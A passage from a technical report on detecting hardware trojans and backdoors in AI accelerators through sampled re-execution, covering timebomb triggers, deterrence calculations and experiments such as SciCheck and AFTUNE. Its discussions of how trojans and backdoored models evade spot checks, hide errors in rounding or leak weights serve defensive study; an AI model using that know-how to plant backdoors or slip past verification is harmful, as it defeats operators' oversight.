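where $\eta$ is again the learning rate, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H_t$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h$ is 0.01, later training shrinks the error to 37% of its size within 100 steps. If the loss is flat in that direction, nothing pulls the weights back and the error stays. An error of this second kind can leave the loss looking normal while the weights remain different.

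Experiments with random hardware faults show this pattern. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained language models on a single GPU with every random seed fixed, so that two runs without faults ended with identical weights. They flipped bits in the inputs to the GPU's matrix-multiply instructions in a random tenth of training iterations. After 1,000 steps training a 60-million-parameter model, every run with faults had different weights from its fault-free counterpart. The loss stayed close to normal for most of the bit positions they tried. When it rose, the fault was almost always in the backward pass.

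Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured immediate and lasting damage separately in *TrainSDC*. They trained two models of 124 and 135 million parameters, corrupting 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the steps. Faults in several parts of the forward pass raised the loss sharply at first, but the effect faded as correct updates accumulated. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly each word in a text influences the others, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. Faults in the backward pass did similar lasting harm almost wherever they occurred.

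A saboteur would presumably aim for damage that is hard to notice at first but permanent later. Both experiments show that an operator can't rely on the loss curve to reveal a corrupted step. But their faults were random and far more frequent than a careful trojan's firings, so they don't show how much damage one well-placed error could do. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports a similar result for the loss curve on machines with real defects. Pretraining loss stayed similar to that of a clean run while the weights drifted toward a different solution. Comparing the final weights with those of a clean run would reveal the difference, but that requires repeating the whole training.

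Late discovery also means repeating more work. Altenbernd and colleagues found that repeating the latest training step as soon as a detector raised an alarm could effectively limit the harm. An audit after training ends comes too late for that. If step 40,000 of 100,000 was corrupted, the operator has to go back to the last sound checkpoint and repeat at least 60,000 steps. The repeated steps should run on different chips, because the same data on the same chips could set off the trigger again.

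### Set dates

*Bomberman*, by Trippel, Shin and colleagues, presents a tool that searches chip designs for hidden timers. The paper distinguishes triggers that recognise data from triggers that measure time, which it calls ticking timebombs. It defines a timebomb as a trigger with a stored value that moves through a sequence without repeating, and that sets off the payload before that value has taken every possible value. The simplest example is a cycle counter like the 56-bit one described earlier. A designer can disguise the counter by encrypting the count or by advancing it only on irregular events, such as interrupts.

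Trippel and colleagues consider timebombs the most harmful kind of trojan that someone can add at the design stage. The attacker needs no contact with the chip after the sale and doesn't have to know where it will run. A timebomb therefore works even in a machine with no outside connection, where an accomplice couldn't send a secret prompt. But its count starts again whenever the system resets, so to act on an exact calendar date, the chip needs a clock that survives restarts or has to read the date from the data it processes.

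Before the trigger date, $k$ is zero, so re-execution finds nothing. If the chip gets the date from software, a checker could set the clock forward on a spare chip and see whether its results change. Changing the clock doesn't work for a counter inside the circuit, but an operator could put a few chips into service months before the rest so that their counters run out first.

If the payload corrupts every result after the trigger date, a checker that re-runs a fraction $r$ of requests catches it after about $1/r$ requests. At 1% sampling that is 100 requests, which a data center serving a billion requests a day handles in about 9 milliseconds. The delay in reporting a check's result then matters far more than the sampling rate. If that delay is an hour, the data center will have returned about 42 million wrong answers by the time of the alarm, and re-running every request instead of 1% would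 prevent only about a hundred of them.

A payload that fires once on the chosen date is caught with probability $r$, the same as one that fires once on a secret input. It can also do its harm before the check's result is available, for instance by corrupting an answer that somebody acts on within minutes.

If the payload shuts down every chip at once, re-execution does not help. The operator notices immediately but by then has no working chips to switch to. Spare chips of the same design may have stopped too, including any the checker was using for re-runs.

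To shut down simultaneously, the chips need a shared time reference, which simple cycle counters don't provide. If chips start up months apart, their counters also run out months apart. With 10,000 chips and a billion requests a day, each chip handles 100,000 requests daily. If one chip's counter runs out and it starts to corrupt everything, a 1% sample selects one of its wrong results after about a minute and a half on average. The operator might then have weeks to withdraw the other chips, if it recognises a trojan rather than blaming the mismatch on one broken chip. However, restarting the whole data center at once puts the counters back in step.

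### Deterring an attacker who has to stay hidden

The best defence of a low sampling rate is that a small chance of detection may deter an attacker who cannot risk exposure. Cankaya's covert adversary comes from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010). They argued that cryptographers' models assumed either too much honesty or too little to suit business, politics and diplomacy.

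Aumann and Lindell's definition includes a deterrence factor $\varepsilon$. If an adversary's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability $p$, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least $\varepsilon p$. As they explain in the first version of the paper, the guarantee has to depend on $p$ because an adversary who behaves honestly 99% of the time gives the others something to catch only 1% of the time, so no protocol could promise to catch it in half of all runs. A rarely triggered trojan resembles that adversary. The relevant probability is the chance of detecting the trojan given that it fires. For a single firing, this is the sampling rate $r$, so $\varepsilon = r$.

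Aumann and Lindell's protocols have far higher deterrence factors. One party prepares several encrypted copies of a circuit, and the other picks one at random to use and opens the rest for inspection. With ten copies, the deterrence factor $\varepsilon$ is about 9/10, because the second party inspects nine of them. In both these protocols and spot checks, the factor is close to the share of the work inspected, so a checker who re-runs 1% gets a factor of 0.01. Aumann and Lindell also point out that their guarantee "does not preclude successful cheating".

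Whether 0.01 is enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. Let $G$ be the gain if the firing goes unnoticed and $C$ the loss if the check catches it. The expected result of firing once is $(1-r)G - rC$, so cheating does not pay when

$$rC > (1-r)G, \qquad\text{or}\qquad C > \frac{1-r}{r}\,G.$$

At 10% sampling the loss has to exceed nine times the gain. At 1% it has to exceed 99 times the gain.

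A cloud company that secretly serves a cheaper model probably meets this condition. It saves very little on each request, so it has to cheat many times for the saving to matter, and it could lose its customers if they found out. Sampling 1% of answers has a 95% chance of catching it after 299 dishonest ones, and at that point a loss of about a nineteenth of the total gain is enough to make the fraud unprofitable. Jin and colleagues rely on this kind of deterrence when they say that a single detection permanently destroys trust in a provider, and the argument is convincing for their purpose.

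Deterrence is much weaker against sabotage. A single wrong answer that lets a security hole into widely used software could be extremely valuable to an intelligence agency, and there may be no loss 99 times as large. The condition also assumes that an attacker who is caught forfeits the gain. Aumann and Lindell compare letting a caught cheater keep the gain to letting captured bank robbers keep the money, and the strictest version of their definition gives a detected cheater nothing. Spot checks can't ensure this because they happen after the answer has gone out. If the attacker keeps the gain either way, cheating fails to pay only when the sampling rate times the loss exceeds the gain ($rC > G$). At 1% sampling this hardly matters, because the required loss rises only from 99 to 100 times the gain. At 95% sampling it rises from about a twentieth of the gain to slightly more than the gain,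 so even heavy sampling deters only an attacker with a lot to lose.

Sampling also comes too late to deter the designer of a trojan already in the chip, who decided to insert it years earlier, probably without knowing what sampling rate the data center would use. It can still deter an accomplice who has yet to send the secret pattern, but a trojan triggered by a date needs no further action from anyone. Sampling might also discourage designers of future chips.

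Even the accomplice's risk of being caught may not be constant. Jin and colleagues warn that if checks begin while training is still running, a dishonest provider can learn from the enclaves' activity how often checks happen and which blocks are checked most. An accomplice inside the data center could use the same signs to act when a check is less likely. Drawing the sample after the commitment removes this advantage.

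The deterrence condition also assumes that the attacker suffers the loss. A mismatch points to a data center or a chip, not to the engineer who changed the design. If investigators would identify that person in one case out of ten, the expected loss at 1% sampling falls to a thousandth of $C$, so $C$ would have to exceed 1,000 times the gain. If they would never identify anyone, no penalty would be large enough to deter the attacker.

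Cryptographers have faced a milder form of this problem. *Calling Out Cheaters* observes that in the basic covert model, a victim who detects cheating can't prove it to a third party such as a judge. The paper adds a certificate that the victim can publish and nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. A signed record of a failed spot check could serve a similar purpose against an operator, but it would prove only that the chip produced a wrong result if used against the chip's designer.

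Detection still has consequences for the manufacturer and for whoever planted the trojan. Customers know who made the chip, and as Trippel and colleagues note, replacement is the only complete remedy for a hardware flaw. Replacement is expensive and damages the manufacturer's reputation, so manufacturers have a reason to watch their own engineers and suppliers. Whoever planted the trojan risks losing it in every chip of that design once someone finds it in one. A government that had spent years placing a trojan for use in a crisis would probably not trigger it for a small gain. In the crisis itself it would have much less reason to hold back, and a 1% sample would miss a single activation 99 times out of 100.

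## Trojans that researchers have built into neural network accelerators

Researchers have published designs for trojans in AI accelerators since 2018, mostly for small networks that classify images. Whether a spot check would find one depends on how often the trojan alters a number during ordinary work and whether the checker compares that number or only the final answer. Some designs almost never act on ordinary inputs, while others alter the computation for every request but change the final answer only when the attacker wants them to.

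### Triggers that ordinary inputs rarely match

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, chose one image as the trigger and calculated the input values it would produce at one layer. When those values appear, the trojan changes the outputs of a few neurons (the units that make up a layer), which causes the later layers to produce a wrong label. In software simulations with networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, this worked for 95–100% of trigger images, depending on the layer and the setup. On average, altering about two of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth layer was enough to make the digit network misclassify its trigger image, and altering about 23 was enough to force a particular wrong answer.

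The altered network gave the same label as the clean one on every ordinary test image. This amounts to re-executing the whole test set and comparing only the labels. But the standard test sets hold only 10,000 images each, so by the rule of three, as many as three in 10,000 ordinary images could still get a different label. The comparison would also have missed any case where the trojan changed the scores behind a label but not the label itself. A spot check that happened to pick the trigger image would show the wrong label.

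In *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), Zhao, Hu and colleagues put a trojan in the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between an accelerator and its memory. The trojan's designer doesn't need to know which model the chip will run. The trigger is an image of a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and it worked in every test, even after noise, resizing, cropping or a slight rotation. Once triggered, the trojan replaces some of the values passing between layers with zeros. Doing this throughout the layers that extract features from the image cut accuracy by more than 90%. The trojan takes up 0.088% of the memory controller's area.

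A trigger that tolerates noise will also fire on some ordinary images. Among 1.28 million ordinary photographs, the simplest version fired on about two in 10,000, according to the paper's table of results (its text gives a rate ten times higher). At the lower rate, 1% sampling would find a mismatch after 500,000 requests on average, which would take 43 seconds in a data center that handles a billion requests a day.

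Doubling the recognition circuit, so that an image has to pass two tests, eliminated the false firings on the same photographs. Zhao and colleagues expect the two rates to multiply, which would give one false firing in 25 million images, or one every two and a half days on average. This assumes that the tests fail independently. The 1.28 million photographs are too few to confirm this, because they rule out only rates above about 2.3 per million, which would mean a false firing about every hour.

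A checker can easily detect values replaced by zeros by comparing the numbers inside the network, but the output label often stays the same. When Zhao and colleagues zeroed values in the last layers, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share they zeroed, so most images kept their correct label when the share was small. In such cases, a checker who compares only labels would miss many of the times the trojan fired.

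### Firings that seldom change the answer

A trojan from 2024 creates a much wider gap between what the hardware does and what a user sees. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues modified a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They targeted a network that reads traffic signs. The attacker gets a copy of the model in use, works out which few weights to change so that the network reads a stop sign with a certain sticker as "right of way", and loads the new values into the trojan.

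Once active, the trojan replaces 30 weights as they enter the chip. The model file stays the same, so its hash still matches. The attack worked 78% of the time with a sticker covering 6.25% of the image. The trojan makes the circuit 0.24% larger but doesn't slow it down.

The trojan replaces the weights whenever the target model runs, whether or not the sticker is in the picture. It therefore fires on every request to that model, although drivers would see a wrong answer only at signs with the sticker.

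Comparing labels on ordinary images would reveal little. Rounding the original model's weights to 8 bits had already reduced its accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, and the versions with replaced weights stayed at about 94%. Some labels may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, leaving the average accuracy about the same.

Comparing scores is more promising. The attacker retrains only the network's last layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the values $a_i$ from the layer before. If the trojan adds $\delta_{c,i}$ to the weight that connects value $i$ to class $c$, the score changes by

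$$\Delta z_c = \sum_i \delta_{c,i}\,a_i.$$

Replacing weights leaves a score unchanged only if the values they multiply are zero or the changes cancel out. The accelerator uses 8-bit fixed-point numbers, which it can add without rounding errors. Software that follows the same rules should therefore match an untampered chip exactly, so the checker would not need to tolerate small differences. If the replaced weights shift a score on every ordinary image, randomly checking 1% of requests finds a mismatch after 100 requests on average, even if no image contains a sticker.

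However, most of the weight changes involve one neuron, which the attacker picks because the sticker activates it strongly. On an ordinary image that neuron may output zero, or so little that the shift disappears when the chip rounds the score. If only one image in a hundred shows a difference, the mean wait grows to 10,000 requests. Warnecke and colleagues report the success rate and the accuracy but not how far the scores move on ordinary images, so the real fraction is unknown. They suggest, but did not test, comparing many of the chip's outputs with those of the same rounded model in software, and say that this could reveal discrepancies but not the backdoor or its trigger.

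A later design avoids this weakness by moving the permanent change from the chip into the model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) altered up to three neurons in image classifiers so that those neurons respond unusually strongly to a small square patch. The altered model still labels patched images correctly on its own. A trojan on the chip monitors the neurons and, when they respond to the patch, raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

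With one altered neuron, the attack changed the label of every patched image, and with three it changed 93–100% of them. On hardware without the trojan, at most 0.6% of patched images got the attacker's label. The division of work also keeps the circuit small. Amgain and colleagues contrast this trojan with an earlier one by Ye and colleagues, which compares 72 bits of the input image with a stored pattern and needs more circuitry for a longer pattern.

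On an ordinary request, the trojaned chip and the trusted hardware both run the altered model and should get the same scores, so the check passes however strict it is. The trojan did not change accuracy on ordinary images in any configuration. A spot check would show different labels only if it sampled a patched image. This makes the design much harder to find by random sampling than the Xilinx trojan, even though both react to a small mark in an image.

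The result also depends on which weights the checker loads. In one of the two scenarios Amgain and colleagues consider, the owner trains a model and sends it to the hardware vendor, who alters it. If the checker re-runs requests with the owner's original weights instead of the vendor's copy, ordinary requests can reveal the alteration. One network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 71.6% to 68.8%, so at least 2.8% of its predicted labels must have changed. A checker that re-runs 1% of requests and compares only the labels would find a mismatch after at most about 3,600 requests on average. In the other scenario, the owner downloads a model that the attacker has already altered, so there are no clean weights to compare with.

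### Trojans that damage ordinary answers

Some trojans alter so many ordinary results that even sparse sampling would find them quickly. Their designers were trying to get past the short tests run before a chip goes into service.

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) inserted a trojan through FINN, an open-source program that turns a trained network into a circuit for an FPGA. The trigger counts requests. The payload acts on every fifth request in one version and on all requests from the fifth onward in the other. FINN's own check runs a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the count never reaches five. The strongest payload gives every image the same label. When it stayed on, it reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.96% to 10.12%, about the same as guessing.

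Spot checks don't have this blind spot because they use results from normal service, where the counter keeps running. With that payload and 1% sampling, a checker comparing scores would find a mismatch after about 500 requests on average if the trojan acts on every fifth request, or about 100 if it stays on.

The mildest payload lowers one class's score on every fifth image. This changes the label only if that class would otherwise have had the highest score, which happens on about one image in ten, so at most about 2% of labels change. Accuracy on small photographs fell by 0.90 percentage points. A checker who compares labels would need between 5,000 and 11,000 requests on average to find this payload. Comparing scores could again take as few as 500, provided the class's score is usually positive.

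Repeating a suspicious request on the same chip would reproduce the error only about one time in five, and not at all if the operator restarts the chip first. Ahmed and colleagues note that an attacker could make the periodic version trigger less often by having it count to a larger number.

*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a trojan that needs no extra circuit. Logic locking makes parts of a chip compute correctly only after someone enters a secret key, which protects the design from theft by the factory. Xu and colleagues searched for wrong keys that cause errors mainly on one class of input. In their largest test, such a key reduced accuracy by 74% on the chosen class and by an average of 1.7% on other inputs.

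An attacker who sells chips with this key gets a backdoor triggered by ordinary inputs from the chosen class, such as photographs of one person. This also exposes the backdoor to detection by sampling. Even if nobody submits an input from the chosen class, the chip makes errors on 1.7% of other inputs, so re-executing a random 1% of requests would find a wrong label after about 6,000 requests. The trusted hardware must hold the correct key, or it will make the same errors.

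The six trojans in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* gradually alter a model's weights, so accuracy declines over time. On a small digit-recognition network, final accuracy fell by up to 83.6 percentage points, to as low as 15.2%. A checker gets many chances to find this damage because the changes remain in place. Early changes may be small enough to pass as rounding, but each further change makes a mismatch more likely.

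### Payloads that leave results unchanged

A trojan that only leaks data leaves the answers correct, so it passes every comparison even if the checker re-runs every request. But it needs a channel to the outside, and the chip's power consumption can serve as one. Ahmed and colleagues cite work by Lomet and colleagues, who measured the power used by FINN accelerators and worked out, with over 95% accuracy, how the circuit divides up its calculations and how many bits it uses for its numbers. They used no trojan, and they recovered the accelerator's settings, not the weights. A trojan could make the signal much stronger by switching a few idle circuits on and off to encode the weights. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking a model with seven billion 4-bit weights would take about 11 months, and someone would have to record the power signal nearby.

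Stolen weights can also help an attacker alter results later. The Xilinx attack, for example, starts with a copy of the deployed model, which a leak could supply.

Some leaks change the output. For example, a payload could hide secret bits in the last digits of the scores, where they look like rounding error. A re-run would then differ slightly from the record, and the check would catch the leak only if the tolerance was tight enough. To detect a leak through the power supply, the timing of memory accesses or a radio signal, the checker has to measure that channel directly.

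A trojan can also sabotage a chip by putting extra electrical stress on certain transistors, which causes no errors until they wear out, perhaps years later. The mismatches will then look like those of an ageing chip, because the transistors really have worn out.

### What the designs ran on

None of these trojans ran on a data-center accelerator. The table shows where researchers tested them and how much circuitry they added.

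| Trojan | Platform | Networks | Added circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Software simulation | Seven-layer image classifiers | Not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | Circuit design, with the payload simulated in software | Image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG16 | 0.088% of the memory controller |
| Xu and colleagues | Locked accelerator designs | Several, the largest being ResNeXt29 | None |
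| Warnecke and colleagues | FPGA | VGG-16, traffic signs | 0.24% |
| Amgain and colleagues | Circuit design | LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, image classifiers | At most 0.10% |
| *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* | FPGA | LeNet-5, digits | About 0.30% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | FPGA | Two small image classifiers | Up to 6.71% |

The percentages are hard to compare because the host circuits differ so much in size. The same three-neuron circuit from *HAMLOCK* takes up 0.10% of a compact VGG-16 accelerator but less than 0.004% of a larger one for ResNet-18. Zhao and colleagues' trojan covers about 800 square micrometres, roughly a millionth of an 800-square-millimetre data-center chip, so added area would be practically useless there as a sign of a trojan.

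It's less clear how well the attacks themselves would transfer. Warnecke and colleagues argue that theirs would work on chips such as Google's TPU, an AI accelerator with a similar architecture, but they did not test one. Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs, the graphics chips that run most large models, because they study specialised chips for small devices.

Clements and Lao, Zhao and colleagues, Warnecke and colleagues, Amgain and colleagues, and Ahmed and colleagues also did not test their trojans against random re-execution. Amgain and colleagues came closest to a broad test of defences. They tried nine methods that look for backdoors in a model or its inputs or try to remove them, but none of these compares a chip's output with a trusted re-run. The waiting times above therefore come from published firing rates and accuracy figures, and nobody has measured them on a working system.

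### Accelerators for language models

Much less published work deals with trojans in chips that run language models. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 *IEEE Micro* article by Dharavath and colleagues on trojans in accelerators for transformers, the type of network behind language models. According to Ahmed and colleagues' summary, such attacks severely reduce accuracy with very little extra hardware. If accuracy drops on ordinary requests, spot checks should find these trojans as quickly as they would find the counter-based ones above.

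Help Net Security's article on *HAMLOCK*, *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, points out that the evaluation covers only image classifiers, although the same kinds of accelerators now run language models. A co-author told the site that monitoring a model's internal behaviour while it runs can be very effective against backdoors. Such a monitor could observe every request, whereas low-rate re-execution checks only a few, but it would have to recognise abnormal behaviour without a correct result for comparison.

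A text trigger would probably be harder to find by chance than an image trigger. The fractal detector must tolerate some variation because a camera never captures the same image twice, and that tolerance causes its false firings. In a language model, a given word enters the network as the same list of values each time, so a trojan could require an exact match with a long, unusual phrase that ordinary traffic would almost never contain.

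A trojan's effect also depends on where its payload acts. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) describes the typical parts of a language-model accelerator, including memory controllers that move the weights and the key-value cache. The cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, so the chip doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. If a memory trojan set part of the cache to zero, the chip could compute every later token in that answer from the damaged values.

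An error that stays in the cache would give a checker more chances to detect it than an error in a single token. Re-running the model from the recorded text builds a correct cache, so the scores of many later tokens could differ from the recorded ones, even where the chosen words are the same. If the record includes the scores, a checker who re-runs a few random tokens from every answer might therefore catch a trojan that fires in only one answer. Each check has to process all the preceding text again to rebuild the cache, which takes much more computation than processing only the few tokens being checked.

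## Experiments with sampled re-execution of training and inference

Researchers have tested sampled re-execution mainly against dishonest operators who fake or alter a large part of a training run, and it catches them about as often as the sampling formula predicts. None of the experiments involved a hardware trojan, and their high detection rates don't extend to a trojan that corrupts a single step.

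### Early systems

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* that whoever trains a model save its weights at regular intervals and record the data used at each step. A verifier finds the largest weight changes between neighbouring checkpoints in each epoch (one pass through the training data), re-runs those steps, and accepts them if the new weights are close enough to the recorded ones. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger's shortcuts tend to produce large ones. They argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

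Later attacks disproved this. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a loose tolerance and a predictable choice of steps let a forger pass the check with little computation. Forged records don't concern an honest operator who suspects its own chip, but both weaknesses would also help a trojan. A verifier that re-runs only the steps with the largest weight updates would probably never check a step where the trojan made a small, well-aimed change to the weights. Random selection at least gives every step some chance of being checked.

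*GOAT*, the 2020 system that clips gradients inside an enclave, chooses the training steps it checks at random. To see how much clipping helps, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues attacked image classifiers during training. The attacker poisoned one batch after another until the network reliably gave trigger images the wrong label, then stopped, and resumed if the backdoor faded. Poisoning randomly chosen steps did not work. They used the number of poisoned steps in 267 models where the attack succeeded to calculate how much of the training the enclave would have to check for a 99.9% chance of detection. They report that checking this much is 2 to 20 times faster than running all the training in the enclave.

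In one of their examples, which appears to cover rare trojans, the attacker corrupts five steps in every 100,000, and checking about a tenth of the steps catches the attack with a probability above 99.9%. Their formula gives that result only for a run of about 1.4 million steps, which would contain 69 corrupted ones. In a run of 100,000 steps with exactly five corrupted, checking a tenth of the steps catches at least one only 41% of the time.

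*GOAT* also made each check cheaper. Suppose the graphics chip reports that the product of two $N \times N$ matrices $A$ and $B$ is $C$. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the enclave can draw a random vector $v$ and test whether

$$A(Bv) = Cv.$$

Freivalds' method, published in 1977, checks a matrix product $C$ with about $3N^2$ multiplications instead of the $N^3$ needed to recompute it, and a wrong $C$ is very unlikely to pass. It roughly doubled the enclave's speed on one family of networks (VGG) but improved it by only about 20% on another (ResNet). If each spot check takes half as much computation, a checker can do twice as many, which raises the chance of catching a single firing from 1% to 2%. The method assumes exact arithmetic, so the test needs a tolerance when numbers are rounded.

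### Predicted and measured pass rates

*SciCheck* tests the sampling formula most directly. It trained real networks, re-ran real segments, and counted how often cheating went undetected, whereas Xia and colleagues simulated which steps would fail in their audits.

The three networks were small, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters each. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple stack of layers, sorted particle-physics events. A convolutional network (CNN), a type designed for images, told cats from dogs. An autoencoder learned to reproduce handwritten digits. The main experiment had 1,620 training runs, a quarter of them honest. Two further experiments, which changed only how the verifier trained its own reference model, brought the total to 2,700 runs.

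Each run consisted of segments of 50 steps, and the verifier drew ten segments at random. For each one, it loaded the recorded starting weights $w$, re-ran the 50 steps to get new end weights $\hat{w}$, and compared these with the recorded end weights $w'$:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert}.$$

The error $e$ is the gap between the two end points divided by the distance the weights moved during the re-run. The verifier set the tolerance at ten times the largest error it measured when re-running segments of its own honest training.

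The dishonest scientist fabricated part of a run by stopping training early and submitting the last genuine checkpoint for every remaining step. The recorded weights in a fabricated segment don't change, which makes $e$ equal to 1. No verifier's tolerance was above 0.84, so any fully fabricated segment that the verifier drew would fail. If a share $s$ of the run is fabricated, the probability that all ten draws miss it is at most $(1-s)^{10}$.

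| Share fabricated | Predicted pass rate (at most) | MLP | CNN | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 38% | 49% | 31% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each measured figure comes from 45 runs. With 10% fabricated, 53 of the 135 runs across the three networks passed (39%), reasonably close to the prediction.

The CNN result is further off. Of its 45 runs with 10% fabricated, 22 passed, 21 of them because the verifier drew no fabricated segment. The CNN's training had only 83 segments, so the exact formula for drawing without repeats gives a 30% chance of this per run, compared with the observed 47%. If the draws were independent, 21 or more such misses would occur in only about 1 in 90 sets of 45 runs. That is unusual, but the table contains nine such comparisons, so one outlier of this size isn't strong evidence against the formula. The re-runs worked,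 since every fully fabricated segment that the verifier drew failed.

The 22nd run passed even though one of its draws landed on the segment in which training had stopped. This kind of failure matters more for trojans. The first 35 of the segment's 50 steps were genuine, so the error was only 0.58, within that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. The verifiers' tolerances had to be loose, up to 0.84, because GPUs do not reproduce a CNN's convolutions exactly from one run to the next. Even with these tolerances, the spot check wrongly rejected 3% of honest CNN runs.

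A trojan that corrupts one step leaves the other 49 in the segment genuine, so its error could be much smaller. As a rough estimate, suppose the steps move the weights in unrelated directions. The distance they cover then grows with the square root of the number of steps, and leaving out 15 of the 50 should give an error of about $\sqrt{15/50} = 0.55$, close to the measured 0.58. Leaving out one step would give about 0.14, and reversing it about 0.28. Either would pass under the looser CNN tolerances, even if the verifier sampled the affected segment.

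The verifiers did better against the other two attacks, in which the scientist flipped the signs of some gradients or trained on wrong labels. They rejected all 810 of these runs in the main experiment. But both attacks altered every step, so a single draw would have been enough to catch them, and the result is little evidence of how well sampling works.

*SciCheck* also includes a statistical test that covers every step without re-running any. It compares statistics of the submitted run's gradients with those from the verifier's own training. The test could not recognise fabricated runs, because the scientist had filled the gap with copied statistics plus noise. A trojan's effect on the statistics would be real, but the most useful statistic is an average over the whole run, and one corrupted step among thousands would barely change it.

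### Ten segments against a single altered one

Suppose a trojan fires once during training and its error is large enough to exceed the tolerance. In the CNN's run, this alters one segment in 83. Putting $s = 1/83$ into the formula gives

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{83}\right)^{10} \approx 11.4\%$$

as the chance of detection, and the exact figure for ten different segments is 10/83, or 12%. *SciCheck* acknowledges this limit, noting that a scientist who tampers with one segment to plant a backdoor would be caught only 1.5–12% of the time, depending on the network.

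| Network | Segments in the run | Chance of catching one altered segment | Time for ten re-runs, as a share of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | about 660 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Autoencoder | about 200 | 5% | 5.5% |
| CNN | 83 | 12% | 12.6% |

The last column uses times measured on the 300,000-parameter versions. The chance of catching one altered segment almost equals the share of the training that the verifier re-runs, as the theory predicts. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the verifier would have to re-run 79 of the CNN's 83 segments and about 630 of the MLP's.

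In a run of 100,000 steps, ten draws would detect a single altered segment only 0.5% of the time, but would detect a scientist's fabrication of half the run 99.9% of the time.

### The cost of checking larger models

Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters. These models are tens of thousands of times larger than the *SciCheck* networks. AFTUNE's blocks form a grid, with groups of layers along one side and groups of steps along the other.

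For each step in a block, the enclave repeats the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update for the block's layers. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so the operator stores and hashes the values there only once.

| Model | Block size | Added training time | Enclave time per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 21 seconds |
| 8B | 4 layers × 8 steps | 21% | 48 seconds |
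| 8B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 76 seconds |
| 14B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 30 seconds |
| 14B | 4 layers × 8 steps | 17% | 78 seconds |
| 14B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 122 seconds |

Hashing usually accounts for most of the added training time, because training has to wait for it. The figures are for plain gradient descent. With AdamW, which keeps more state to save and hash, the added time for the 8B model rose from 21% to 33% in the middle configuration, and the time per block rose from 48 to 83 seconds.

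These checks are practical for a small sample but not for the coverage needed to catch a trojan that fires only once. In the middle configuration, the test run for the 8B model took 76 seconds for 128 steps. The model has 32 layers, so the run contains at least 128 blocks. One enclave needs about five minutes to check 5% of them and about 1.6 hours to check 95%, so around 77 enclaves would have to work in parallel to check 95% as fast as the model trains. The accelerators may also have to recompute missing checkpoints before the enclaves can start.

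Inference has the same imbalance. Recording made requests on these two models take 4–15% longer. One check of the 8B model with four-layer blocks took 12.5 seconds, while the request itself took about a third of a second. In a data center with a billion requests a day, running one such check on a random 1% of requests would keep about 1,450 enclaves busy around the clock.

### The fewest blocks an attack must alter

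Jin and colleagues calculated their detection rates from the sampling formula and did not measure them in audits of cheating runs. They assumed the attacker knows the grid and worked out the fewest blocks each kind of attack must alter. The table gives their results for the 8B model with blocks of four layers and eight steps.

| Attack | Fewest blocks altered | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
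|---|---|---|---|
| Skip a quarter of the training steps | A quarter of all blocks | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replace every layer at one step | One for each group of layers | 20% | 87.3% |
| Poison 10% of the training data | 2 | 20% | 35.9% |
| Modify 10% of the parameters at one step | 1 | 50% | 50.0% |

Skipped training is the easiest to catch, but poisoning can also leave many traces. Jin and colleagues cite a published backdoor attack that used 1,401 poisoned samples. With blocks of four steps, these samples would affect at least 22 of the blocks that take in training data, and checking a tenth of them all would catch the attack 90% of the time.

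A trojan that fires once can do its damage inside one block, like the attacker in the last row. It can alter fewer than 10% of the parameters, as long as its error is large enough to matter.

Jin and colleagues planted two published backdoors, BadEdit and Concept-ROT, in four neighbouring layers of the 8B model. BadEdit responds to a trigger in the text, and Concept-ROT responds to a whole topic, in this case computer science. With both backdoors, the outputs of the altered blocks differed greatly from the clean ones, so the chance of detecting attacks like these depends almost entirely on whether an enclave checks an altered block.

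### Errors that hide in low-precision rounding

An attacker who knows the tolerance can try to stay below it. Jin and colleagues found that this is possible during inference with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that accelerators often use to save time and memory. The format keeps only two or three significant digits, so ordinary rounding differences between the original run and the enclave's re-run are large.

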